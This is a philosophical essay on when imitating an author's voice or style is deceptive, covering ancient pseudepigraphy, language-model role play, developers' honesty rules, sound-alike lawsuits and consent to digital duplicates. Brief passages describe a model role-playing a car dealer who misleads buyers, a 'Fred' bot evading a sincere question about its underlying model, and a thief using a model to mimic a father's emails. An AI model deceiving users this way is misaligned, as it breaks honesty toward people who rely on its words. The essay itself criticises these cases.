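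The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman thinks this view is completely wrong. In *Forgery and Counterforgery* (2014), he argues that pagan, Jewish and Christian critics all understood false claims of authorship as literary deceit. In *A Christian Forger Caught in the Acts*, he writes that, as far as he can tell, ancient readers condemned the practice whenever they discussed it. He compares it to cheating on an exam or a tax return, which many people do but nobody defends as a convention. Rodenbiker's *Looking for Gold in Mud* (2024) also describes such works as common but unfavourably received. According to Patheos' *Armin D. Baum’s Critique of Bart Ehrman’s Take on Pseudepigraphy*, Baum broadly agrees with Ehrman in his rejoinder, but makes exceptions for some works, such as those written in the names of the ancient patriarchs.

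Coogan and Moss (2024), in *The Textual Demiurge*, object that both camps imagine an author working alone. Secretaries, many of them enslaved, took dictation, edited drafts and added material to texts that went out under the name of the person they served. Writing in another person's name was therefore part of many people's daily work, and can't by itself make a text a forgery. This correction is useful, but it mostly concerns people writing for someone who wanted the text written, which can't be said of an apostle who had been dead for centuries.

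The best test case is Salvian, a presbyter in Marseille, because his own defence survives. Around 440, he issued a treatise called *Timothy to the Church*, which told rich Christians to give away their property. Readers took the author to be Timothy, the companion of the apostle Paul. Bishop Salonius of Geneva, a former pupil of Salvian's, wrote to ask why the treatise carried Timothy's name, and warned that people might class it among the apocrypha, the writings falsely credited to biblical figures.

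In his reply, which Pearse (2013) reprints in English in *Salvian, Letter 9, to Salonius*, Salvian refers throughout to "the writer" and never admits to being him, as Pearse (2013) notes in *Why did Salvian place the name of Timothy at the head*. He first argues that the question is pointless, because readers profit from a book and not from its author's name. He then says that God tells people to do good works in secret. He also says the writer was humble and feared that his own insignificance would weaken the book's authority, since readers "do not consider so much what they read as whom they read".

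Salvian says the writer chose the name "Timothy" because it expresses God's honour, just as he thinks Luke addressed his books to "Theophilus" because that name expresses the love of God. He adds that the writer was so scrupulous he sometimes feared even white lies.

These reasons conflict. In *A Forger Who Was Caught*, Ehrman points out that if Salvian borrowed Timothy's name to give the book authority, the name can't have been just a symbol, because a symbolic Timothy had no more authority than Salvian did. Salvian's other reasons, modesty and secrecy, don't help him either, since leaving the treatise anonymous would have satisfied both. Replying to a reader's comment, Ehrman also distinguishes forgery from the use of a pen name. He would be using a pen name if he published as "Marcus Batheltron", but committing forgery if he published as Stephen King.

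However, Pearse (2013), in *Some notes on the transmission of Salvian's "Ad Ecclesiam" and Letter 9*, thinks Salvian probably sent the treatise out with the letter at the front, because copies of the full text from both France and Germany have it there. If so, many readers had an explanation before they began the treatise, much as La Bruyère's readers had a note about Montaigne. But Salonius evidently read the treatise without the explanation, or he wouldn't have needed to ask, and the letter still conceals who "the writer" was.

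I think Ehrman has the better argument in this case, mainly because of Salvian's own remark about readers. Aphthonius's lament for Niobe loses nothing when people know he wrote it. The name "Timothy" could lend the treatise authority only among people who didn't know where it came from. We can test many imitations by asking whether they would still serve their purpose if everyone concerned knew the truth. A user who rehearses a difficult conversation with a model playing their employer already knows the truth and benefits anyway. A fundraising letter in the voice of a bishop who never saw it would probably raise less money if its heading disclosed that.

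### Role play in language models

The performance view seems to suit a chatbot, because in a sense a chatbot is always playing a part. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain that the developer starts the conversation with text hidden from the user. This text describes a character, typically a helpful assistant, and may include sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as that character plausibly would. The ordinary assistant is therefore a role too, and if a user asks for Hemingway, the model takes on another one. In their view, it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath.

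"Role play with large language models" compares a model to an improviser rather than to an actor in a scripted play, who has studied one definite character in advance. In its example, a user plays twenty questions with a model and finally asks it to reveal the object it was thinking of. The model will name something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. A model playing Hemingway presumably hasn't settled on a particular Hemingway either. It might give the views of the young reporter in Paris on one attempt and those of the old man in Cuba on the next.

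Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model can't literally lie, because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, but that it can play a character who lies. In their example, someone prompts a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. To play a dishonest dealer well, the model must mislead a buyer about a car's age if the buyer knows only its mileage, and about its mileage if the buyer knows only its age.

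Honesty rules can still apply to models even if every sentence they produce belongs to some role. When a user asks for the capital of France and gets "Paris", the answer is role play in this sense, but the user isn't playing and will rely on it. The car buyers aren't playing either. Shanahan and colleagues don't accept role play as an excuse, and observe that a user tricked into sending real money to a real bank account would get little consolation from learning that the model was only playing a role.

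"Role play," as applied to a language model, describes how the model produces text. Searle and Walton describe an understanding that an audience shares, and only that kind of understanding can make a false sentence harmless. So a defender of the performance view needs the user to know that Hemingway is a character, and the fact that the assistant is also a character doesn't help.

The paper also concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to become commercial assistants. The paper says it is unclear how well the role-play metaphor applies after that further training. The point about the car buyers holds either way.

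### The developers' honesty rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents setting out how they want their models to behave, and each makes room for performance.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to avoid even white lies, as well as false impressions created by technically true statements. But these norms govern *sincere assertions*, which a speaker puts forward as true in their own voice. Role play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying, nor does a persuasive essay or one-sided argument that somebody has requested. These, like the ambulance answer, are *performative assertions*, which speaker and audience both understand are not the speaker's own first-person claims.

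The constitution also lets a business that builds a product on Claude give Claude another name and personality. Claude may then decline to reveal which model the product uses, but it shouldn't actively deny being Claude. It should also never deny being an AI to a person who directly and sincerely asks.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* came to a view very close to Searle's from a different starting point. OpenAI told its models that, by default, they should not mislead users, developers or third parties, whether by stating falsehoods or by withholding important information. In one example, a user writing a satirical article wanted made-up government statistics. The model could supply them, because OpenAI didn't count a statement as a lie when the user had no "reasonable expectation of truth". The same reasoning covers role play on request, since a user who asks the model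 to play a pirate doesn't expect what it says about itself to be true.

A second example is harder to defend as performance because the user doesn't know about the pretence. A developer tells the model that it is a bot called Fred and must not reveal to users that it is based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. A user asks whether it is based on GPT-4. OpenAI's approved answer was "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The document allowed this because explicit instructions could override the rule against lying, but it cautioned that using a model's output to mislead others might break OpenAI's usage policies. Whatever the commercial reasons for secrecy, the answer is pretence meant to deceive, like impersonating someone to get past the Secret Service.

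OpenAI has since replaced that text with a version organised around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency as one of the five, and explains it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

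### When somebody asks who is speaking

The Fred example shows that the performance defence covers only people who share the pretence. Someone else's agreement, such as a developer's, doesn't extend the defence to the person reading the answer. People can also stop sharing a pretence they once understood. Someone who has talked for months to a model playing a dead parent may begin to wonder whether they are really talking to their parent.

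The performance ends for anyone who sincerely asks who is speaking. Someone playing Nixon in a game of charades can stay in character with the other guests, but not with a police officer who comes to the door and asks who they are. But a sincere question may sound the same as one asked in play. A user who asks an AI imitating Hemingway, "Are you really him?" may want a reply in character, such as "Who else would drink this much?", or may be frightened or confused and sincerely want to know.

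The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an example of this problem. An actor in a scene with a fire shouts "Fire!" as the script requires, perhaps adding "I mean it! Look at the smoke!" Then the theatre really catches fire. The actor shouts the same words to warn the audience, but they think he is still acting. No phrase could prove that he is serious, because a playwright could have put the same phrase in the script.

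So a model has to judge from the rest of the conversation whether a question is sincere, and it will sometimes be wrong. Staying in character when the user really wants to know is the worse mistake, because it turns the performance into a lie, while stepping out when the user was only playing interrupts a game they can restart with a sentence. When the signs are mixed, it seems better to step out. That doesn't help the cousin with the screenshot, who never joined the game and may not realise there is anything to ask.

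## The view that a close imitation makes a claim of its own

The performance view is of little help to people who encounter an imitation without knowing it is one. Defenders of the third view start with these people. They hold that an imitation close enough to pass for the real thing can mislead even if nobody attaches a false name to it, because the likeness is itself a reason to believe that the target wrote or said the words.

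The "claim" is a suggestion made by whoever presents the imitation, since a paragraph or song can't literally claim anything. In one form of the view, the suggestion is that the person imitated is speaking. In the other, it is that somebody achieved something, such as playing a difficult piece at full speed, which can be false even when the work is credited to the right person.

### The person behind a style

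Long before computers, scholars used style to work out where texts came from. *Style* (2011), an encyclopedia entry, describes how Renaissance editors learned to date classical texts and detect forgeries from changes in language over time. A convincing copy of a style is therefore false evidence of origin, whether or not the copyist wants anyone to rely on it.

The philosopher Jenefer Robinson offers a reason why readers find a person in a style. Hopkins and Riggle (2021), in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, quote her 1985 description of style as "an expression of qualities of mind, attitudes, interests, and personality traits" that seem to be the author's own. For Robinson, a writer's way of describing a room or introducing a character is like a person's way of dressing. So counting the short sentences and the "ands" in the café paragraph wouldn't fully describe its style. A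 reader would also have to ask what sort of person writes like that, and might answer that it is a guarded person who trusts physical things more than talk about feelings.

But authors don't always resemble their books. In Robinson's example, Tolstoy was arguably "querulous and intolerant", but the personality expressed in *Anna Karenina* is compassionate. Robinson therefore assigns the personality to an *implied author*, the person readers imagine behind the work. Kendall Walton similarly writes of an *apparent artist*, the maker a work seems to have. For Walton, a picture in a timid style is one that looks as if somebody made it timidly.

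A language model wrote the café paragraph one token at a time, without revising, though it reads like the work of a patient writer who kept crossing out adjectives. In *Selfy Stories*, a University College London podcast, Baron and Harberd discuss a difficulty in Robinson's account that is especially plain here. Baron objects that a style can't "express" an implied author, because that author doesn't exist until the words do. She prefers to say that the style creates one. The model's words create a guarded, observant person who never existed, and readers who know Hemingway's books will be tempted to think of that person as Hemingway.

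But audiences can resist this temptation and imagine an apparent maker without believing in one. Walton remarks that Half Dome, the cliff in Yosemite, looks as if a gigantic bread knife had sliced it, and visitors can enjoy that look without believing in the knife. Currie points out in *The agency in art* (2021) that an artist can also work slowly to make a picture look quickly made, and viewers who know this can still enjoy the appearance of speed.

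Hopkins and Riggle also distinguish what puts a work in a particular style from what makes that style a particular artist's. The café paragraph is in Hemingway's style because of features like its short sentences, and the style is his because he developed it. Neither fact settles who wrote the paragraph, since other people can write in Hemingway's style, as entrants to the Imitation Hemingway Competition did.

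*Artistic style*, Robinson's 1998 entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a stricter theory, in which style must express the artist's real character. A forgery then has no style, even if nobody can distinguish it from the original. This would make every imitation a kind of sham. Defenders of the third view might welcome that, but the theory doesn't help readers, who can't tell from the page that the style is missing.

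For most published prose, a recognisable style is a good clue to who wrote it but doesn't prove it. Thousands of people have tried to write like Hemingway, and readers can normally check the byline.

### Why a voice is more like a signature

A handwritten signature is useful because one person normally produces it, hardly anyone else produces it by accident, and other people rely on it without checking. A familiar voice is useful for the same reasons. Before sound recording, hearing a friend's voice meant that the friend was nearby. Long after recording was invented, a familiar voice answering questions on the telephone still meant that the friend was on the line, unless a skilled mimic was imitating them. Voice models have removed that assurance, but people still identify their friends by voice.

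The style of a private message can also imply who wrote it. Suppose a thief prompts a model with a man's old emails and has it write to his daughter from an address she doesn't know. The email is unsigned, but like her father's emails it has no capital letters, has three exclamation marks after anything about the dog, and ends with an apology for going on. The writer claims to have lost the code to her front door and asks her to send it. Nobody has told her that her father wrote the email, and the address doesn't suggest him. Defenders of the false-attribution view say that style only supports an attribution that the context has already made, but here she would attribute the email to her father almost entirely because of its style.

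### Two singers who didn't do commercials

American judges have had to decide what a voice conveys when nobody names the singer. The leading case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, was preparing nineteen television commercials with songs from the seventies, meant to remind young professionals of college. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes for the ten it couldn't get. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down after learning that the job was a commercial.

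The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record". The agency had a licence for the song, "Do You Want To Dance", and didn't use Midler's name or picture. Several people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her, and many of Hedwig's friends thought Midler was singing.

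The trial judge compared the agency's conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against it. Midler couldn't rely on copyright law, because a voice can't be copyrighted. The appeals court still sided with her, noting that people recognize a friend on the telephone from a few words and that a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face. The court said Ford and its agency had "used an imitation to convey the impression that Midler was singing for them".

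That sentence is very nearly the third view, but the ruling covered only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The judges declined to condemn every vocal imitation in advertising. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that company officials conceded at the trial that followed that Hedwig had been instructed to imitate Midler. The University of Oregon's *J385*, a set of course notes on communication law, gives Midler's award as $400,000.

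Three months after the appeals court's ruling, another agency did much the same thing to Tom Waits. *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 1992) describes what happened. Waits, whose singing voice is famously raspy, refused to do commercials and had often said so in interviews. The agency, Tracy-Locke, wrote a radio advertisement for SalsaRio Doritos based on his song "Step Right Up", a parody of advertising. It found a singer in Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had performed Waits's songs with his band for ten years and had perfected an imitation of his voice. The musical director told Carter not to expect the job, since such a close resemblance could cause legal trouble.

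He got the job. During the recording, the agency's executive producer asked him to tone down the imitation, but nobody liked the toned-down version. On the day the commercial was due out, a Tracy-Locke executive spoke to a lawyer by phone for ten minutes, and the lawyer advised that a singer's style of music isn't protected. The executive had mentioned only the "feeling" of the music, not that the singer sounded like Waits.

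More than 250 radio stations broadcast the advertisement. Waits heard it while a guest on a Los Angeles radio programme, and he spent days telephoning friends to tell them that he wasn't the singer. A jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for misappropriating his voice, plus $100,000 for false endorsement. The appeals court struck out the $100,000 only because it compensated him twice for the same loss.

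Midler's appeal had rested on the taking of her voice. Waits also sued for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, arguing that the advertisement misrepresented him as a supporter of the product. The jury had to decide whether ordinary consumers would be confused about whether Waits sang on the commercial and whether he endorsed the chips. Many witnesses testified that they had believed he was the singer. The Ninth Circuit held, for the first time, that imitating an entertainer's distinctive voice could support a false endorsement claim.

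This part of the case is the better evidence for the third view because it depends on what listeners believed, which the claim over the taking of a voice may not. The trial judge told the jury that people familiar with Waits's voice must have believed he was singing, and that being "reminded" of him was not enough. But the appeals court noted that this instruction added a requirement of actual confusion to the *Midler* test, and it declined to say whether the addition was correct. The Oregon notes also list a $403,000 award to the game-show presenter Vanna White over a Samsung advertisement featuring a robot whose wig, gown and jewellery resembled hers. Presumably nobody took the robot for White, so using someone's identity to sell things may be wrong more because of a lack of consent than because of deception.

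Frito-Lay and its agency argued that they had copied only Waits's style, and Waits's own lawyer agreed that style was unprotected. On the endorsement claim, though, the jury could consider his singing style along with his voice when deciding whether people would be confused. This seems sensible, because a style of singing or writing can help to fool people even though nobody owns it.

### The voice called Sky

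In May 2024 OpenAI had a similar dispute over a voice that it said wasn't an imitation. Grantham-Philips (2024), in *OpenAI says chatbot voice is ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’*, reported that ChatGPT had offered five voices since the previous September. After OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, some users said that one of them, Sky, sounded like Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted just the word "her" on social media on the day of the demonstration.

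A week later OpenAI announced it would pause Sky. It agreed that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice", but said that Sky's voice "belongs to a different professional actress using her own natural speaking voice". It wouldn't name the actress, citing privacy. Johansson responded that Altman had asked her to voice the system the previous September, that she had declined, and that her closest friends couldn't tell Sky's voice from hers. The Washington Post then reported that OpenAI had hired the other actress months before Altman first approached Johansson.

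If that is right, the actress wasn't imitating anyone, and she can hardly be at fault for how she talks. Anyone who thinks closeness alone is deceptive would still have to condemn her. The view is more plausible if the wrong is using a likeness to make people mistake one person for another. Altman's post would then be some evidence against OpenAI, since it invited people to think of the film, but they could do that without believing that its star recorded the voice. The users in Grantham-Philips's report said that Sky sounded like Johansson, and the judge in the Waits case told the jury that sounding like someone is not enough. The confusion of Johansson's friends is stronger evidence, but they could have mistaken one woman for another because their voices were similar.

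### The same voice in a bar

Tribute bands, impressionists and actors are the obvious counterexamples to the first form of the view. They imitate real people as closely as they can, often for money, and we don't usually think they are lying. Carter is a good example because he did the same imitation in two settings. For ten years he sang as Waits with his own band, and presumably nobody in the audience thought he was Waits. When he sang that way on the radio, people thought they were hearing Waits.

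The likeness alone did not deceive the band's live audiences, who could see that Carter was singing. Radio listeners heard only the voice, and they heard it in a commercial, where famous singers sometimes perform for money.

The objection defeats the claim that a close imitation always suggests the target's authorship. It doesn't defeat the weaker claim that an imitation suggests this by default when people have little else to go on and good reason to trust what they hear or read. Anyone who puts out an imitation in those conditions has to give people some sign that the target didn't produce it, much as Barb, after saying she had to work, could have added that she might get to the party anyway. An impressionist usually does this by being visible. A humorist can do it by exaggerating, since few people would believe that Hemingway wrote about rain that fell downward and in little drops. A cloned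 voice on the telephone has neither safeguard, so the caller has to say that the voice is cloned. The café paragraph needs much less explanation, at least if it appears somewhere that people don't expect Hemingway's own work.

This means that saying nothing about authorship can be deceptive even without a misleading trunk, box or label. Defenders of the false-attribution view could accept this and keep their view by treating a familiar voice as a kind of name. They would then agree with the third view about the telephone call, and the remaining disagreement would mostly be about the word "attribution".

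### What the pianist did

The second form of the view concerns achievement, and Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* states it best. In its example, two friends, Smith and Jones, have just listened to a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. Smith is thrilled by the pianist's control, speed and accuracy. That enthusiasm disappears when Jones explains that the pianist recorded the music at practice tempo and the engineers sped it up.

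The sounds have not changed, so a formalist like the writer Arthur Koestler would have to call Smith a snob, or at best confused. But Dutton thinks Smith has understood that part of the achievement in playing Liszt is producing the notes with ten fingers. Smith had been admiring something he wrongly believed a person had done.

Dutton argues that all art is performance in this sense, even a painting that has hung on a wall for centuries, because somebody had to solve problems to make it. For example, fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, which were difficult to harmonise. Ghirlandaio might shrink the cloak and tone it down with grey, while Filippino Lippi might cover the robe with the cloak. A viewer who doesn't know the rule will see pleasant colours but miss how the painter solved the problem.

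Dutton borrows another example from the American philosopher John Dewey, who imagined people enjoying an object they took for a primitive artefact and then learning that it was an accident of nature. Dutton says they could still call it angular, and perhaps even graceful, but not economical or witty, because that would be giving credit to a maker.

For Dutton, forgery is therefore one kind of misrepresented performance. The distinction that matters to him is "between correctly represented artistic performance and misrepresented artistic performance", and naming the right artist isn't always enough to represent a performance correctly. A musician who promises an improvisation and then plays a piece prepared in advance has misrepresented the achievement. A wrong name can also do little harm. Dutton thinks some decent stanzas by Keats could turn out to be Shelley's without readers having to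 change their minds about what the poet had achieved.

The Joyce Hatto scandal later tested these ideas. Hatto, an elderly English pianist, became admired for a huge series of recordings that other pianists had made. Her Brahms Second Concerto, for example, was Vladimir Ashkenazy's. In Edge's *Shoot the Piano Player*, Dutton calls her a plagiarist rather than a forger. To forge a performance, she would have had to record a Beethoven sonata herself and sell it as a lost recording by someone like William Kapell. The playing was real, but listeners were wrong about who had played and how remarkable the achievement was for that person. ArtsJournal's *Piano, Plagiarism, & Personality* quotes Dutton's remark that an interpretation will sound somewhat different depending on whether you think the pianist is 74 and near the end of her life or a 24-year-old competition winner.

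### Writing from a life nobody lived

Dutton's argument applies readily to language models. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a war correspondent's dispatches, has it describe a night in a cellar under shelling, and posts the result under an invented name. Nobody has attributed it to the correspondent, and few readers will recognise the style. They will still admire the flat, careful sentences because they wrongly believe that the writer was there, frightened, and kept taking notes.

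A reader of this dispatch will wrongly credit a person with writing it, which a model did in seconds, and with having been in the cellar. The second mistake matters more because readers will treat the dispatch as evidence of what happened there. The same scene in a novel would mislead nobody. The problem arises in writing that people value partly for the writer's experience, such as a memoir or a letter of advice from someone who has stopped drinking.

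Some readers will feel let down even when the facts are accurate. When Dutton presented an early version of the paper in 1977, Walton commented that if God is as powerful as people suppose, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement. The result was "too easy to be impressive", like the speeded-up Liszt. A reader who learns how quickly a model produced a moving page may react the same way. Experiments can measure how common that reaction is, but by Dutton's argument it isn't just prejudice, because the reader was admiring an effort nobody made.

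The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the damage went well beyond disappointed readers. In his Atlantic essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), he compared AI systems that pass for human with counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats whoever ends up with it and makes everyone a little less willing to trust real banknotes. Similarly, if people can't tell whether they are dealing with a person, they may stop trusting the people they meet online, and Dennett thought democracy and human freedom depended on that trust. He called counterfeit people the most dangerous artefacts in human history. He wanted the law to punish anyone who makes them or passes them on, and he wanted AI systems to carry something like the hidden patterns that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes.

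Dennett's argument applies even when an AI imitates no one in particular. The dispatch from the cellar is counterfeit in his sense even if it resembles no real correspondent's work, because its readers think a person wrote it. His worry about trust is a good one, and it is more pressing because these imitations cost less to produce than forged banknotes. But his comparison with money covers only systems that people take for human. A chatbot that sounds like Hemingway isn't counterfeit if its user knows it is a chatbot, just as play money isn't counterfeit.

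### Crediting the engineers

Dutton's piano recording example shows why his argument doesn't rule out all AI imitation. He imagines a time when speeding up recordings has become normal and album covers credit the engineers for it. Listeners would then say, "Don't they do marvellous tempo-engineering at Columbia". Dutton says he wouldn't object. Once Smith knows what the engineers did, he can admire them for it.

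A notice that a language model wrote the dispatch, after training on a real correspondent's work, would correct the reader's idea of the achievement in the same way. The reader could still admire the prose, the correspondent who developed the style, or the people who built the model. The notice would also keep readers from mistaking the dispatch for testimony. So the second form of the view gives no reason to object to an AI imitation whose origin is clear to its audience.

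How much a writer has to disclose will also change. Dutton observes that airbrushes, electric stage lighting and synthesizers altered what counts as an achievement in their arts, and nobody now feels cheated by stage lighting. If most people come to assume that models draft most business letters, a company that doesn't disclose its use of one will mislead hardly anyone. People will probably take longer to assume this about condolence letters, if they ever do.

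The bad-Hemingway contest illustrates what the second form adds. If someone enters the café paragraph, the judges already know that Hemingway didn't write it, so they would learn nothing from a notice reading "after Hemingway". But they are judging how well a person can be funny in his style for one typewritten page, and they believe that the entrant has tried. An entrant who used a model without saying so has misled them. Admitting it would correct their belief, though the entrant would probably not win the prize.

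## The view that imitation needs the person's consent

Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a model on a living novelist's books, has it write a new thriller in her style, and prints "Written by AI in the style of" on the cover, followed by her name. The cover tells readers the truth, so she has no complaint under the first three views. Defenders of the fourth view think she still has one, because the publisher used something of hers without asking.

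She might say that her way of writing is part of who she is. She might also say that people will buy the thriller instead of her next book.

### Copying part of a person

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm develop the first complaint in their work on *digital duplicates*, AI systems that partly recreate a real person and can act without anyone directly controlling them. A chatbot that answers questions as Hemingway is a digital duplicate, but the café paragraph isn't, because it can't act. Danaher and Nyholm hold that memories, beliefs and styles of thinking help to make people who they are, as faces and voices do, so someone who copies these copies part of a person, not just data about them. If Robinson is right that a writer's style expresses a personality, the novelist can say much the same about her prose.

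The difficulty with this view is that writers copy each other all the time. A young novelist who has read all of another writer's books, and now ends chapters the way she does, has also taken something from her, and almost nobody thinks he should have asked. Defenders can answer that he will mix her habits with his own and write perhaps one book every two years, while a model imitates only her style and can write a book in a few hours. That difference is real, but it concerns how much an imitator takes and how quickly, and doesn't show that a style belongs to its author the way a face does.

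The publisher's use of her name is easier to condemn, because the name is on the cover to sell the book. The same goes for Grammarly's Expert Review, which attached real people's names to AI-written advice.

Musicians are now testing how far the identity complaint reaches in law. In 2026 Jason Isbell and several other musicians brought a proposed class action in a Massachusetts federal court against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. According to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, they accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting musicians' "identifying attributes", much as the Borg in *Star Trek* absorb other people and erase their identities. The accusation is unproven, but a company could do what it describes without deceiving any listener. Midler and Waits each objected to a single commercial that used a hired imitator, so a ruling for Isbell would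 probably extend the law well beyond their cases.

### Competing with the person

The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, makes the second complaint on behalf of the whole profession. It argues that companies built their models on copyrighted books without paying for them. It also argues that people now use the models to produce cheap works that dilute the market and displace human-written ones, so fewer authors will be able to earn a living. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives this worry some support, since readers preferred the fine-tuned imitations to work by trained writers. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, has said that nobody could imitate individual creators' styles so well and so cheaply before.

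But competition alone doesn't show that imitation is the problem. If the publisher's model wrote equally good thrillers in no particular author's style, the novelist might lose just as many sales. Her complaint would then be about cheap books in general, or about the use of her work in training. The imitation matters when readers want more of her work specifically. A reader who has finished her detective series and can't wait two years for the next instalment might buy an AI sequel but wouldn't be tempted by a generic thriller.

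Consent to training is different from consent to imitation, though people often confuse them. In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan, 2026), an interview about the experiment, the researchers say the "central ethical issue is consent", because authors may have no real control over whether their books go into systems that can imitate them. That concern is mainly about training. An author could license her books for training and still not want anyone to publish imitations of her. A user can also paste three of her pages into a prompt and get an imitation from a model that never trained on them.

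In *AI Best Practices for Authors*, the Authors Guild asks writers not to have AI imitate another writer's distinctive style or voice "in ways that harm the works", and warns that doing so could lead to claims of unfair competition. The wording is odd, since one would expect the harm to fall on the writer, but the condition makes the advice narrower than a demand for permission. A teacher's handout in a living novelist's style does no harm, while fifty AI sequels to her series might.

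### Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions

Danaher and Nyholm set out conditions that they hope most people could accept, whatever their moral theory. On their principle, it is permissible to create and use a digital duplicate if all of these hold:

1. The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It does at least some good, which can be as little as amusing somebody.
3. People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
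4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
5. The situation isn't one that calls for the real person.

On this view, the person must know who is copying them and why. They should also be able to try the duplicate before anyone else does, veto its release, and withdraw consent later. A new use requires asking them again.

DigiDan, a model that imitates the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is one duplicate that meets the consent requirement. Anna Strasser and colleagues built it with Dennett's explicit agreement and were open about what it was, though readers can find its text hard to distinguish from his. Dennett wanted to outlaw counterfeit people, but he could consistently agree to DigiDan because nobody was passing it off as him.

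The fifth condition covers a problem that neither consent nor disclosure can fix. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a busy person who builds a duplicate of themselves to chat with their spouse every evening. The person has consented, and the spouse may know it is a duplicate. It still seems wrong, because a spouse wants the other person's attention and not just a conversation.

Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible. They allow that someone might sometimes relax a condition, so an imitation that lacks consent isn't automatically wrong. But they are reluctant to relax the consent condition. They consider an objector who asks why he may paint a picture of his boss and throw darts at it behind his bedroom door, but may not build a duplicate of his boss for the same purpose. They reply that a digital duplicate is unlikely to stay private,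 and that building one means gathering a lot of personal data about the boss.

That reply works well for a boss, whose emails and habits the employee has no right to collect, but poorly for a novelist's style, which anyone can study in a library. It also depends on the imitation being able to act on its own once released, which a page of pastiche can't do. So the case for requiring consent is strongest for a duplicate that talks and gives opinions as the person, and it weakens the closer the imitation comes to copying only sentence structure.

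### Consent without honesty

Ghostwriters write in other people's voices with those people's agreement, so the consent view has no objection to them. Only readers might have a complaint, depending on what they expected. Few people think a president writes every speech, and audiences mostly want to know whether the president stands behind it. A retired footballer's memoir may have a ghostwriter the buyer has never heard of, but the buyer can still assume that the footballer lived through the events and approved the account. A celebrity's first novel is a worse case, because readers will credit the celebrity with writing it, and a ghostwritten love poem is worse still.

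New guidelines on AI in ghostwriting concentrate on the ghostwriter and the client, who sign the contract. Mediabistro's *Ghostwriters Just Got an AI Rulebook. Here’s What’s in It* (2026) describes the guidelines, which a working group convened by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters released on April 22, 2026. The group sorts uses of AI into three categories: administrative work (such as transcribing interviews), research and brainstorming, and text generation. It asks ghostwriters to tell clients about all three, and clients to tell ghostwriters when source material they provide came from a model. The group, which includes several members of the writers' society ASJA, hopes to set "a common baseline for the industry".

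Mediabistro mentions no duty to tell readers anything. That is understandable for a contract between two parties, but it means a client and a ghostwriter can follow every rule and still mislead the people who buy the book.

The Authors Guild asks authors to tell readers when a book contains an appreciable amount of AI-generated text. This includes authors who fine-tune a model on their own books to produce new work in their own style. The Guild thinks this raises fewer ethical concerns than imitating someone else, apart from the use of unlicensed books to train the underlying model. But it still wants readers to be told, even though the author being imitated has fully consented.

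AI also makes it easier for people to consent to words they have never seen. A client normally reads a ghostwritten book before publishing it and, by publishing it, takes responsibility for what it says. Some social media stars have released chatbot versions of themselves that talk to thousands of followers, and no star could read all of those conversations. Even if the star willingly agreed to the chatbot, followers are deceived if they think the star is typing, though not if they know it is a chatbot.

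### Honesty without consent

It is just as common for an imitation to be honest without the person's consent. When Proust published his pastiches about the Lemoine affair, two of the writers he imitated, Henri de Régnier and Émile Faguet, were still alive. The pieces carried Proust's name, so they would have been honest even if he hadn't asked either man, or if both had refused.

Requiring consent would fall hardest on the imitations that most need protecting. Pompous authors are the ones worth parodying, and they would refuse permission. Critics also use pastiche to show how a writer's techniques work, and they couldn't do that freely if the writer could refuse. These seem good enough reasons not to require consent for short, openly signed pastiche.

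The AI thriller at the start of this section is a harder case. It is as honest as Proust's imitations, but it is neither criticism nor a joke, and it uses a living writer's name to try to take some of her market. The publisher seems to have treated her unfairly, but it hasn't been dishonest, and a clearer label on the cover wouldn't help her.

### What death changes

A dead writer can't give permission, so Danaher and Nyholm recommend asking people before they die. If nobody asked, they think the person keeps some interest in how others use their likeness, and that this interest fades with time. They suggest a waiting period, possibly modeled on copyright, which usually lasts seventy years after death. After that, they write, "anyone is fair game for duplication". They allow for exceptions during the waiting period, such as a duplicate of an important politician made for research.

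Even a duplicate of someone long dead can be in poor taste. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a duplicate of John Stuart Mill that argues for tyranny and the subjection of women. They doubt that making it would be strictly wrong, but think a good person would prefer not to.

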